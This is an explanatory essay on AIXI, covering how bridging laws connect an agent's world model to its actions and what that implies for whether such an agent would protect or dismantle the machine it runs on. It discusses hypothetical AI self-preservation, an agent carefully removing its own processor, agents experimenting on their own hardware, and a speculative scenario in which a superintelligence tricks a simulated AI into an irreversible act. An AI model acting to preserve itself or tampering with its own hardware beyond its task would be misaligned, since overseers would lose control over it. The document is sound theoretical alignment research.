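# Bridging laws in AIXI: how an agent's world model connects to its own actions, and what this means for self-preservation

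## How AIXI predicts and chooses

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. It takes everything the agent has done and perceived so far and returns the agent's next action, in any environment that a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The name comes from AIξ, where the Greek letter xi stands for the probability distribution the agent uses to make predictions.

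No computer can run AIXI exactly. Researchers have built simplified approximations, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small version of poker without access to the rules. But neural networks easily outperform such approximations, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, recommends treating AIXI as a description of strong AI that leaves out the engineering, rather than as a plan for building it. AIXI is attractive because its definition is complete, so the question of whether such an agent would protect the machine that runs it can, at least in principle, be answered from the formula. The answer depends heavily on how the formula treats the agent's own actions.

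### The loop between agent and environment

At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t and the environment returns a percept e_t = o_t r_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. The agent's history is the sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … up to the present, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

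Hutter gives the example of a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI. Its observations are camera images and microphone signals, and its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. Its reward might combine its battery level, the condition of its body parts and a teacher's feedback. Rewards can also be rare. For example, a chess player might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step.

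*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Two tapes connect them. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on the first tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the second, and the agent reads the percept. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The agent and environment can therefore affect each other only through these actions and percepts.

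If the agent knew the environment's program, and there were finitely many actions, percepts and steps, it could find the best course of behaviour by checking every possible one. Choosing is harder when the agent does not know its environment and has to predict it.

### Solomonoff induction

Hutter based AIXI's predictions on a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In it, a passive observer sees a string of symbols and tries to predict the next one.

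The theory measures the simplicity of a string x by its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity near one million, because no program much shorter than the list prints it.

Now take a universal Turing machine U, which can run any program, and fill its program tape with coin flips. Any particular program p of length ℓ(p) turns up with probability 2^−ℓ(p): a 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries, a 20-bit program about once in a million. Solomonoff's probability for a string x is the chance that the output of this machine begins with x:

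```
M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),   summed over all programs p whose output begins with x
```

AIXI predicts the next symbol by discarding every program that disagrees with the data so far and combining the predictions of all the rest, giving shorter programs more weight.

This recipe learns to predict well if some computable probability distribution μ generates the data. Solomonoff took the squared gap between M's prediction and μ's at each step, added these up over infinitely many steps, and proved that the expected total is at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. For a μ that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 347 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the gaps must shrink to zero, so M's predictions converge on μ's without the observer needing to know what μ is.

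A function is *lower semicomputable* if some program can produce a rising series of estimates that converges to its value. M is lower semicomputable because a program can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight to the estimate when its output turns out to begin with x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but no one can tell at any point how far below M(x) it still is.

A *semimeasure* is a probability assignment in which the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 can add up to less than the probability of x. M has this shortfall because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards either continuation. These programs can't simply be excluded, because, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, no general method can determine which programs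 compute proper probabilities. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention that the missing probability can be read as a chance that the agent dies, but they regard semimeasures as mainly a technical device.

### Actions as a free input

Solomonoff's theory describes an observer that only watches, so it has no place for an agent's actions, which alter what the agent sees next. Hutter gave the environment a second input, so that it reads the agent's actions as they arrive, in addition to its own program.

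The expression ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) denotes the probability that environment ν produces percepts e_1 to e_t when the agent takes actions a_1 to a_t. Each percept may depend on actions up to and including the current step, but not on later ones. Hutter calls this condition *chronological*.

From ν one can compute how likely a percept is after a given action, but not how likely the action was, because actions come from outside ν and it assigns them no probability. The double bar therefore differs from the similar-looking bar of an ordinary conditional probability, which is obtained from a joint distribution over everything on both sides. Leike and Hutter warn that there is no such joint distribution here. In his original proofs, Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators".

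AIXI's hypothesis class contains every environment of this kind that is lower semicomputable. Its universal mixture is the weighted sum of them all:

```
ξ(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) · ν(e_1:t || a_1:t)
```

AIXI's mixture sums the probability each environment ν gives to the percepts, multiplied by a weight that halves with every extra bit in ν's shortest description. One can also write the mixture as a sum over programs q, where each program has weight 2^−ℓ(q) and counts if it outputs exactly the percepts e_1 to e_t when given the actions a_1 to a_t. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes each such program as a deterministic environment that reads actions and writes percepts back. The two versions agree up to a constant factor. Leaving out random environments loses no generality, because each one is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

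No term in the sum is negative, so ξ is at least 2^−K(ν) times ν for every environment ν in the class. If the true environment is in the class, the cumulative probability that the mixture assigns to any sequence of percepts can therefore be lower than the true probability by no more than this fixed factor. The convergence proofs for AIXI depend on this inequality.

AIXI learns by Bayes' rule. After each percept, it multiplies the weight of every environment by the probability that environment gave to the percept, and then rescales the weights. Environments that predict percepts well gain weight. AIXI's actions do not change the weights, because the environments do not predict actions. AIXI therefore learns nothing from its own actions alone, and it never assigns a probability to what it will do next.

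### The choice of an action

In Hutter's one-line version, with the symbols used here and a lifetime of m steps, the action at step t is

```
a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_t + … + r_m] · Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^−ℓ(q)
```

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of only those programs q that reproduce both the real history so far and one imagined continuation of it to step m. The square bracket contains the reward from that continuation. The alternating Σ and max operators to its left cover all continuations. Each Σ averages over the possible percepts at a step, and each max picks the best action for that step, given what the agent would have seen by then. The argmax at the far left returns the first action of the best plan.

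The calculation represents the agent's future actions as maximisations. An outside forecaster would assign probabilities to what the agent might do tomorrow, but the formula uses whichever action will be best then. It also assumes that the action the agent chooses tomorrow will reach the environment unchanged.

There is a flaw in the one-line version. Leike proved that it does not correctly maximise expected reward. It counts only percept sequences that run all the way to step m, and a semimeasure can put some of its probability on sequences that break off earlier. The reward earned before the break then goes missing. The repaired definition adds up reward one step at a time. With h for the history so far and V(h) for the value of being in it,

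```
V(h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V(h a e)]
```

where V is 0 once the lifetime is over. Leike considers this a minor correction. It does matter for how the equations handle an agent that stops receiving percepts.

The following example uses all the parts and is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the class contains only two environments, ν1, described in 1 bit, and ν2, described in 2 bits. The agent has two buttons, L and R, it lives for two steps, and its percept is a reward of 1 or 0.

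| Environment | Prior weight | Chance of reward 1 after L | Chance of reward 1 after R | Weight once L has paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| ν2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 |

Rescaled to add up to 1, the prior weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Pressing L gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, and pressing R does so with probability 5/12. The agent also considers the reward it can expect from the second press. If L gives 1, the best second press is L again, with an expected reward of 19/28. If L gives 0, the best second press is R, with an expected reward of 11/20. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, the expected reward from the second press is 5/8. It is also 5/8 if the agent starts with R, because the two buttons are equally informative in this example. The total expected reward over both presses is 29/24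 for starting with L and 25/24 for starting with R, so the agent presses L first.

If the reward is 0, the weights become 1/8 and 3/16, or 2/5 and 3/5 after rescaling. L now has an expected reward of 9/20 and R has 11/20, so the agent switches to R. The update multiplied the weights by 1/4 and 3/4, which are the probabilities of the reward *given* L. It did not treat the agent's choice of L over R as evidence.

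### What AIXI learns about actions it never takes

Solomonoff's guarantee partly carries over to AIXI. In the 2000 paper, Hutter proved that the predictions of ξ converge to those of the true environment μ along the actual history, with the same kind of bound in terms of K(μ).

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses an imagined onlooker to show why the known bounds for sequence prediction apply to an agent that chooses its own actions. The onlooker already knows the agent's policy and predicts the whole history, including the actions. For every environment ν, the onlooker has one hypothesis, the stream that ν and this policy produce together, and gives it the same prior weight as the agent gives to ν. The policy contributes the same factor to every hypothesis, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The onlooker's problem is therefore ordinary sequence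 prediction, and the bounds apply.

The argument works for *on-policy* predictions, which are about the stream that the agent's own policy generates. The theorem does not cover *off-policy* predictions, which are about what would follow if the agent did something else. AIXI therefore learns the value of what it does, but may stay wrong forever about the alternatives.

The on-policy guarantee does not ensure that the agent finds the better button. Suppose the two buttons are changed so that L gives a reward of 1/2 at every step in both environments. Pressing R once fixes the reward for the rest of the agent's life, at 0 in ν1 and at 1 in ν2. With prior weights of 2/3 on ν1 and 1/3 on ν2, R is worth an average of 1/3 per step and L is worth 1/2, so the agent presses L. Both environments give the same reward for L, so the weights do not change and the agent faces the same comparison at the next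 step. It will press L until it dies, even if the true environment is ν2. Every prediction it makes about L is perfect, so the guarantee holds throughout.

Real instances of AIXI can get stuck in the same way. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture, called a dogmatic prior, that gives very high probability to endless zero reward as soon as the agent departs from that policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the rewards it expects do not fall too close to zero, and because it never departs, it never discovers that the prediction is false. The construction is artificial, but the mixture is a legitimate universal mixture that differs from the usual one only in the choice of universal Turing machine. Solomonoff's observer recovers from an unlucky choice of machine after a bounded number of errors, but an agent may never recover, because its actions affect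 which evidence it sees.

Hutter noted part of this difficulty in the 2000 paper. For AIXI to act like an agent that knows μ, its predictions must also converge for actions it does not take, and some relevant environments do not ensure this. He still expected AIXI to eventually learn every problem that matters. Laurent Orseau later proved that in some computable environments, AIXI does not achieve the best possible long-run reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, explains that this happens because a Bayesian agent eventually judges its current policy good enough and stops exploring.

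*From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as optimal, in that it sets the upper bound on the Legg–Hutter score, which measures intelligence as expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. This is correct, but nearly true by definition, since AIXI maximises expected reward under that kind of weighting. Leike and Hutter show that the original AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the bottom if the score uses a different universal machine. For questions about an agent's own hardware, the on-policy limit matters more, because the general theorem covers only predictions about actions the agent takes. A sensible agent never tries to dismantle the computer it runs on, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI would predict the results correctly.

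### The player at the video game

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their world, introduces AIXI through the example of Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, so he considers every possible game. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

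In AIXI's mathematics, Alexei's button presses correspond to the actions a_t, the pictures on the screen to the percepts e_t, and the games he might be playing to the environments ν. The game can surprise Alexei, and he can change his tactics in response, but nothing that happens on the screen can directly alter how he makes decisions.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist. The term refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances. Applied to an agent, it means that the agent is separate from its environment, interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels, and has a policy that no event in the environment can overwrite. The private work tapes in Hutter's model formalize this separation. AIXI also differs in kind from every environment in its hypothesis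 class, because it is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the universal mixture is lower semicomputable but the agent that plans with it is not.

Hutter often describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning only that it interacts with one. In the later literature, "embedded" instead describes an agent that is a physical part of the world it reasons about, which is the opposite of a Cartesian agent.

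A robot controlled by AIXI would be a physical object, and Hutter recognized that this raises questions the formula does not obviously answer. One he left open in 2012 is whether an agent like AIXI can learn self-preservation or needs some of it built in. The formula contains actions and percepts but no robot, so AIXI can represent motors, cameras and batteries only as part of some environment ν. That environment must then also include a bridging law, which specifies where in the modelled world the actions arrive and the percepts originate.

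## What a bridging law says

AIXI has to predict percepts, and it can't derive them from a physical theory's description of the world alone. For example, predicting the next image from a robot's camera requires knowing where the camera is and how it turns light into numbers, as well as the laws of physics and the state of the room.

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) makes the point with an extreme case. Writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another, gives an endless string (1 10 11 100 101 ...) that contains every finite string of bits. If some finite string encodes the complete history of our universe, the endless string contains that history, and a program of a few lines can generate the whole string. But the program is useless for prediction, because its output also contains every other possible history, and specifying where ours occurs takes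 about as many bits as writing it out in full.

Hutter therefore splits a complete theory into two programs. Program q generates the universe, which he pictures as the data file of a high-resolution 3D film that starts at the big bang. Program s reads this file and extracts what one observer sees. He uses a video camera as the observer to avoid disputes about human perception. Program s contains the camera's location, its orientation and the limits of what it can register. Of the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, he selects the one with the smallest total length, Length(q) + Length(s). If q generates the string of all binary numbers, q is very short, but s has to contain the whole history of the universe, so the total is too long for the pair to be selected. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) presents the rule as a repair for multiverse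 theories, which describe so many universes that they predict nothing until someone specifies where the observer is.

The same comparison applies in astronomy. A model with the Sun at the centre has simpler planetary motions than one with the Earth at the centre, so its q is shorter. But astronomers observe from Earth, so the Sun-centred model's s needs an extra step to convert its coordinates to Earth-based ones. If both models fitted the data perfectly, Hutter would prefer the Sun-centred one only if it saved more bits in q than it added in s.

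### The three parts of a hypothesis

Hutter's camera only watches, so s is an input bridge and nothing more. AIXI also acts. A program in its hypothesis class that models a physical world has three parts: the physics, including the world's starting state; an input bridge, which extracts percepts from some place in that world; and an output bridge, which injects the agent's actions at some place. Such a program might run as follows:

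```
set the world to its starting state
in each cycle t:
    read the action a_t from the action tape
    write a_t into the world at the output place     (output bridge)
    run the laws of physics up to the next cycle     (physics)
    read the world at the input place
    translate what is there into a percept e_t       (input bridge)
    write e_t on the percept tape
```

For a robot, the output place might be the wires from the computer to the motors, and the output bridge would set their voltages. The input place might be the cable from the camera, and the input bridge would turn its voltages into pixel values. A percept includes a reward, so the input bridge also has to locate the reward signal, for example on the wire from a button that a teacher presses. The bridges also need to get the timing right, since the physics may go through billions of tiny steps between actions.

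Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, describe the same two translations. One translates the basic quantities of a physical theory, such as a quantum wavefunction, into pixel values. The other translates the agent's actions into the signals that drive a robot's limbs. Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent needs both because the laws of modern physics give no observer a special role and contain no term for "my camera" or "my arm".

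A program without an output bridge can still predict percepts, but it ignores the action tape. It predicts the same rewards whatever the agent does, so it can't make AIXI prefer one action to another. Other programs in the class produce percepts from a table or a formula without modelling a world, so the concept of a bridging law doesn't apply to them.

### Cai, a tile in a small world

Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, explains the problem using an imaginary agent called Cai. Each of Cai's percepts is a group of four colours, which can be cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). So far Cai has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it has to predict the next group.

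Cai's hypotheses describe a closed grid of three by three tiles. Each tile is white, black or gray, and its next shade depends only on the tiles that share an edge with it. Cai is the black tile in the centre, so only four tiles can affect it directly. The colours in each group represent these neighbours in the order south, west, north, east.

Bensinger's Hypothesis A combines complex physics with a simple bridge. In its physics, adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. In its bridge, black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. Under this bridge, the third group, CYCM, means that the south tile was black, the west white, the north black and the east gray.

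Hypothesis B has only one physical law: adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades. It compensates for the missing laws with an exception in the bridge, where a gray tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. Under this hypothesis, the north tile in the third group was gray, not black. Both hypotheses account for everything Cai has seen, but they differ on what the grid contains and what Cai will see later.

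Cai needed a bridge to test the physics of either hypothesis against the colours, because the grid consists of shades at positions and the percepts are a sequence of colours. Bensinger calls this mismatch a "type error", a programmer's term for an operation on the wrong kind of data. Renaming the shades cyan, yellow and magenta would not help, because a cyan tile in a hypothesis is still not a perceived patch of cyan, and some rule has to connect them.

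Hypotheses A and B differ in both physics and bridge. Hypothesis C keeps the physics of A and changes only the bridge, adding a new exception that makes a gray tile to the *west* look cyan. The second colour in all four groups is yellow, so the west tile has always been white and the exception has never applied. A and C give the same shade for every tile at every moment, past and future, and the same colours for everything Cai has seen. They differ only when a gray tile reaches the west, where A predicts magenta and C predicts cyan.

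Bensinger notes that bridges can also connect an agent's experience to its own hardware, for example if the agent senses how much memory its computer is using. Other bridges can run from a decision to its effect. Cai takes no actions in Bensinger's example, but suppose it could choose the shade of the centre tile. In Hypothesis A's current grid, this tile is black and has white tiles to its west, north and east, so under A's laws it should stay black. If Cai chooses gray, the output bridge makes the tile gray anyway, and the neighbouring tiles then react to it under the ordinary laws.

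### How the bridge adds to a program's length

Hutter's rule for cameras keeps the universe and the observer in separate programs, but AIXI's formula does not. The universal mixture weights whole programs, and each program is a single string of bits. Nothing in the formula marks where the physics ends and the bridging law begins, so a designer has no separate place to write the correct law.

AIXI can use bridging laws without having them built in. A commenter on Bensinger's post describes an input bridge as a function that locates the agent's machine in the modelled world and returns the bits at its inputs. The commenter argues that such a function would emerge from AIXI's formalism because it helps predict percepts.

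The bridging law still affects a program's weight, because it takes up bits. If the parts share no code,

```
ℓ(program) = ℓ(physics and starting state) + ℓ(input bridge) + ℓ(output bridge)
```

The program can be shorter if its parts share code. For instance, if the input and output cables leave the machine side by side, both bridges can use the same description of where the machine is.

The following table applies this sum to Cai as a pure observer, without an output bridge. The lengths, in bits, are invented.

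| Hypothesis | Physics | Bridge | Total | Prior weight relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: elaborate physics, plain bridge | 60 | 10 | 70 | 1 |
| B: plain physics, exception for the north | 30 | 22 | 52 | 2^18 = 262,144 |
| C: A's physics, exception for the west | 60 | 22 | 82 | 2^−12 = 1/4,096 |

The exception adds 12 bits to both B and C. In B it makes the physics 30 bits shorter, for a net saving of 18 bits, but in C it saves nothing. A and C have the same physics, so their relative weight depends entirely on their bridges. Both have assigned the same probability to every percept Cai has received so far, so Bayes' rule has left the ratio between them at 4,096 to 1.

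Output bridges work the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the physics takes 1,000 bits, the input bridge 200 and the output bridge 150, for a total of 1,350. A rival with the same physics and input bridge but an output bridge of 160 bits has 1/1,024 of the weight. This ratio changes only when the two output bridges lead to different predictions.

Bensinger explains why both parts of a hypothesis should count towards its complexity. If bridges didn't count, one could claim that the universe consists of a single apricot and connect each of its atoms to some complicated experience with a separate rule. If bridges had to be extremely simple, the agent would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own experiences.

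He also argues against building a fixed bridge into an agent, because its designers are not certain how its percepts arise from physics and its hardware may change during its lifetime. If the fixed bridge were wrong, the agent could not correct it. AIXI partly avoids this problem because its mixture contains every computable bridging law, but its two tapes stay fixed.

### Injecting actions into a modelled world

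A complete physical model of a robot includes the computer that controls it. On its own, the modelled physics would determine the voltages on the computer's output wires without using the action tape. The output bridge overrides these voltages.

In a LessWrong discussion of AIXI, one contributor wrote that the simplest environment that fits AIXI's experience would presumably be a short program for the physical universe, plus code that injects the agent's actions at the machine's physical output ports and extracts percepts at its input ports. The contributor called this extra code "supernatural". The word suits the output bridge best, because that bridge changes the voltage on a wire with no physical cause in the modelled world, while the input bridge only reads the world.

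The override is hard to notice while the machine is working, because the injection code in the model puts the same action on the wire that the real circuits compute and put there. The model becomes inaccurate if something destroys the machine but leaves its ports intact.

Suppose a falling weight crushes the robot's processor, but the motors, the camera and their cables survive and still have power. Even if the hypothesis models the crushed chips in perfect detail, its program still reads the next action from the tape and sets the voltages on the motor cable, so the modelled arm moves. The camera cable still carries images, and the input bridge still turns them into percepts. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the agent will go on seeing, acting and collecting rewards. In reality the arm would not move, because nothing would be computing any actions.

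Damage to the ports may not end the predicted percepts either. Another LessWrong contributor considers a machine that stores its inputs in a row of capacitors, components that hold electric charge. The input bridge might read the electric field at certain points in space, and those points would still have a field after the capacitors were gone. The program would continue to produce percepts, although they might look like noise.

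These predictions depend on the output and input bridges referring to places. An output bridge that required a working machine would instead predict that the arm stops. AIXI chooses between the two output bridges based on their lengths and the evidence.

### Whether bridging laws privilege the observer

A program with an input bridge computes the agent's percepts, so its other instructions can refer to them with almost no extra code. Kosoy and Appel object that this gives some very strange hypotheses short programs. Their example is a towel thrown over a camera. The resulting percept is about as simple as possible, since every pixel is black, but a full physical description would have to specify the camera, the towel and how the towel blocks light from reaching the camera. A program that already computes the pixels can include a clause such as "once every pixel is black, gravity reverses"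 with little more code than it takes to describe the reversal.

If the clause takes 20 bits (an invented figure), the hypothesis with it has about a millionth of the weight of the one without it. An agent that has never seen an entirely black image has no evidence against this clause or the many others like it. Kosoy and Appel conclude that agents like AIXI would be highly uncertain about the consequences of events that are simple to perceive, even though throwing a towel over a camera should not change physics. They call such reasoning "biased to privilege the observer" and propose a theory without the fixed channels.

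They do not calculate how large this uncertainty would be, which depends on the lengths. A 5-bit clause would have 1/32 of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis and could easily affect everyday decisions, while a 20-bit clause would matter only if the stakes were enormous.

Kosoy and Appel also think that the bridging law probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics. This undermines the common argument that short programs are preferable because the world seems to follow simple laws, since the whole hypothesis is complex even if the laws are simple. Before seeing any data, the agent would consider itself about as likely to be a random clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because a bridge to the dust takes about as many bits to specify.

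The standard reply is that locating the observer takes only a fixed number of bits. Hutter estimates this number by giving the observer an index in a list. About 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics together with gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that (16,000 bits) in its shortest form. By Solomonoff's bound, an extra 111 bits raise the limit on the total expected squared error by only about 38, however long the observer watches.

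Hutter's estimate is hard to compare with Kosoy and Appel's because they cover different things. To use an index of stars and people, a program must recognise a star or a person in the raw state of the universe, then translate the person's nerve signals into percepts. Hutter leaves this translation out of his calculation. He mentions that the program could use the observer's coordinates in space and time instead, which would take slightly more bits. It would then not need to recognise stars, but it would still need the translation. Kosoy and Appel include the translation in both directions but give no figure for it. If the bridge took 16,000 bits, the limit on the error would rise by about 5,500 instead of 38, allowing a much longer but still finite period of learning.

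Kosoy and Appel themselves give several reasons to doubt this reply. One is that learning time can grow much faster than the length of what the agent has to learn. In their example, a game rewards the agent only for entering the right password. A six-digit password takes about 20 bits to describe, but finding it takes half a million attempts on average. This comparison seems too pessimistic for the input bridge, because every percept provides some evidence about it. It is more convincing for the output bridge, since an agent may have to try an unusual action to find out what it does.

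They also point out that a limit on total error still allows a single disastrous error. In their scenario, Mu, a superintelligent agent in a hypothetical universe, simulates the surroundings of a real AI called Kappa. Mu makes Kappa's percepts easy to locate in the simulation. The hypothesis that Kappa is inside the simulation then has a shorter bridging law than the true hypothesis, and Kappa becomes confident that it is simulated. The simulation matches reality until a moment Mu has chosen, when a false prediction leads Kappa to take an irreversible action that benefits Mu. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that this would only work if Kappa could predict Mu's motives in some detail. The scenario is therefore much more speculative than the towel example, but both depend on AIXI letting a simpler bridging law make up for a more complicated world.

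Locating the observer adds only a fixed number of bits to a hypothesis, but this does not resolve the towel example. Solomonoff's bound limits errors only in predicting percepts the agent actually receives. An agent that never covers its camera can believe that covering it would reverse gravity, and this belief will never add to its total error. Similarly, an agent whose processor has always worked has never directly tested whether its actions would still affect the world if the processor stopped working.

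## Rival bridging laws and the agent's own instances

Two kinds of output bridge make the same predictions while the agent's machine works, but different ones once its processor is crushed. A *port rule* writes the agent's action at a fixed physical place, such as the end of the cable to the robot's motors, whatever happens to the machine behind it. An *instance rule* writes the action wherever a working instance of the agent exists, meaning a physical machine that runs the agent's program. After the damage, the modelled arm therefore keeps moving under the port rule and stops under the instance rule.

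AIXI would treat its computer very differently under the two rules. Under the instance rule, losing the last machine means losing all influence over future rewards. The processor does nothing useful under the port rule, and one LessWrong contributor compares it to a noisy, unnecessary component on the same power supply as the parts that matter. A sensible engineer would remove such a component because it draws current, gives off heat and might short-circuit. The contributor expects AIXI to remove the processor very carefully, protecting the parts that relay actions and rewards, rather than smash the whole robot.

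### How a program can recognise the machine

AIXI can adopt the instance rule only if some program in its hypothesis class implements it. That seems doubtful at first, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the class, so no program there can work out what AIXI will do. But the program doesn't need to. The action arrives on the action tape, and the program only has to find the machine and overwrite its output:

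```
in each cycle t:
    read the action a_t from the action tape
    search the modelled world for machines that fit description D
    for each machine found:
        if its processor is intact and has power:
            write a_t at its output                    (instance rule)
    run the laws of physics up to the next cycle
    extract a percept e_t and write it on the percept tape
```

Each step is an ordinary computation on the state of the modelled world. Description D might specify the layout of a circuit board. It could not be "any device that computes the same function as AIXI", because no program can determine, for every device, which function it computes. The instance rule therefore needs a physical test in place of "runs the agent's program". Checking the board's layout would miss a machine that runs the same software on a different board, and it would accept a board whose memory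 has been scrambled.

When the processor fails the check, the program stops overriding the voltages and the modelled physics takes over. The input bridge is separate code, so the program may keep predicting images from the camera. But from then on it predicts the same percepts whatever the agent does. In this program, unlike one in which actions never have any effect, the agent's actions matter until the damage occurs.

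No one has calculated which rule takes fewer bits. The port rule looks shorter because it doesn't check whether a processor works, but it still needs some code for recognising hardware. It has to follow an object, such as the motor cable, rather than fixed coordinates in space, because robots move and even a computer bolted to the floor travels around the Sun with the Earth.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI named Xia, Bensinger (2014) argues that every hypothesis with a realistic view of the agent's hardware has simpler rivals that match it on past data but then make unrealistic predictions. A commenter called Cyan had the opposite intuition, that a program making special predictions about what the agent will experience after smashing its machine has to single out that part of the universe, which should make the program longer. Another commenter, itaibn0,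 replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight has to single out that part, because the agent's actions and percepts are tied to it.

The reply seems correct, and it removes most of the advantage Cyan saw in the realistic hypothesis. Both rules have to refer to the machine or something attached to it, and both override physics there. The instance rule also needs a condition for when the override stops, so the port rule is probably somewhat shorter in the simplest case, with one machine and no damage so far. However, some choices of universal Turing machine would make the instance rule shorter.

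### Whether AIXI would discover its machine

Some commenters expect AIXI to learn about the machine it runs on through ordinary investigation. One imagines AIXI running on a laptop that it can also see. AIXI tampers with the laptop and finds that this changes its experience. For example, flipping a certain bit makes it see blue. The commenter expects AIXI to infer that it is the laptop and that a falling anvil would destroy it.

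Critics replied that AIXI can't represent the thought "this laptop is me". The commenter then gave a version that doesn't need that thought. If AIXI finds the memory location that holds its reward, it will want to keep that location intact, and therefore the laptop too. This version works, but only for the input bridge. By flipping the bit, AIXI learns where its percepts come from, and a hypothesis with the port rule can include that knowledge, so AIXI could guard the reward memory and still remove the processor.

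Cole Wyeth, who has written about AIXI with Hutter, describes a similar view in a comment on Bensinger's post, as a rough summary of Hutter's position. On this view, an agent sees its own actions through its camera, just as people see their own hand when they write. It will learn about its hardware from these images, except possibly the component that generates its actions and holds them in memory. This exception matters because the port rule and the instance rule disagree about exactly that component.

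In another LessWrong comment, Wyeth suggests that an approximation to AIXI might conclude that its hardware runs an approximation to AIXI that pursues the same rewards, and might then defend the hardware because their interests coincide. This would follow if the hardware's output affected the world. Under the port rule it does not, because the program overwrites whatever the hardware puts on the cable, so the agent has no reason to defend the hardware as an ally.

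A test by a commenter called dankane comes closer to separating the two rules. AIXI finds a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own actions, and suspects that BRAIN's outputs really affect the world. Dropping an anvil on BRAIN would be too harmful if the suspicion is correct, so AIXI makes a trivial change that causes BRAIN's output to differ from its own at some unimportant moment. Suppose AIXI chooses "right" at that moment and the altered BRAIN sends "left". Under the port rule, the arm should still go right. If it goes left, the port rule's prediction has failed, and AIXI has seen a case of action corruption, a difference between the action its policy selected and the one its machine carried out. AIXI might then improve BRAIN's hardware so that its outputs are closer to those of the ideal agent.

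Bensinger accepted the scenario as reasonable, but replied that BRAIN would always be "just a tool" to AIXI, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. AIXI would not expect any change to BRAIN to destroy its own stream of inputs and outputs. Dankane answered that AIXI would not need to expect this, because it would have enough reason to be careful if it expected its actions to stop influencing its percepts once BRAIN was gone.

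Dankane has the better argument on whether AIXI would guard the machine. AIXI compares expected rewards, and losing a tool that carries out all its actions would mean losing everything those actions can earn. Bensinger's other concern is harder to dismiss. He thinks AIXI would be less careful with changes unlike any it has experienced, because it would not draw conclusions about itself from what happens to other minds. Dankane's test shows that a small, reversible change to BRAIN affects the arm, but not what destroying it completely would do.

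### Copies as extra channels

An agent with several machines can lose one and still observe the result. In the discussion under *The Problem with AIXI*, itaibn0 imagines an AIXI that runs on machines in different places, all sharing their data. Whenever something destroys one, the agent can no longer see or act there. After a few losses, it should expect the same to happen elsewhere. Itaibn0 asks whether such an agent would still behave irrationally when all its machines were at risk.

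In AIXI's terms, each copy adds an input channel and an output channel. The percept combines the readings from every machine, with a blank for each one that has stopped working, and the action goes to every machine. This fits the standard definition of AIXI, which does not limit what an action or an observation can contain.

The commenter lmm objected that the agent would only discover some odd buildings. If it destroys the one in New York, it can no longer see New York and its equipment there stops moving, although the city seems to carry on as normal. Lmm did not see how this would lead the agent to care about the buildings, or how it would tell them apart from allies that happened to help it. Itaibn0 replied that an ally acts to the agent's benefit, while an instance is something whose actions correlate with the agent's output signal. If an ally always told the agent the truth and did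 what it asked, the agent should value it as it values parts of itself.

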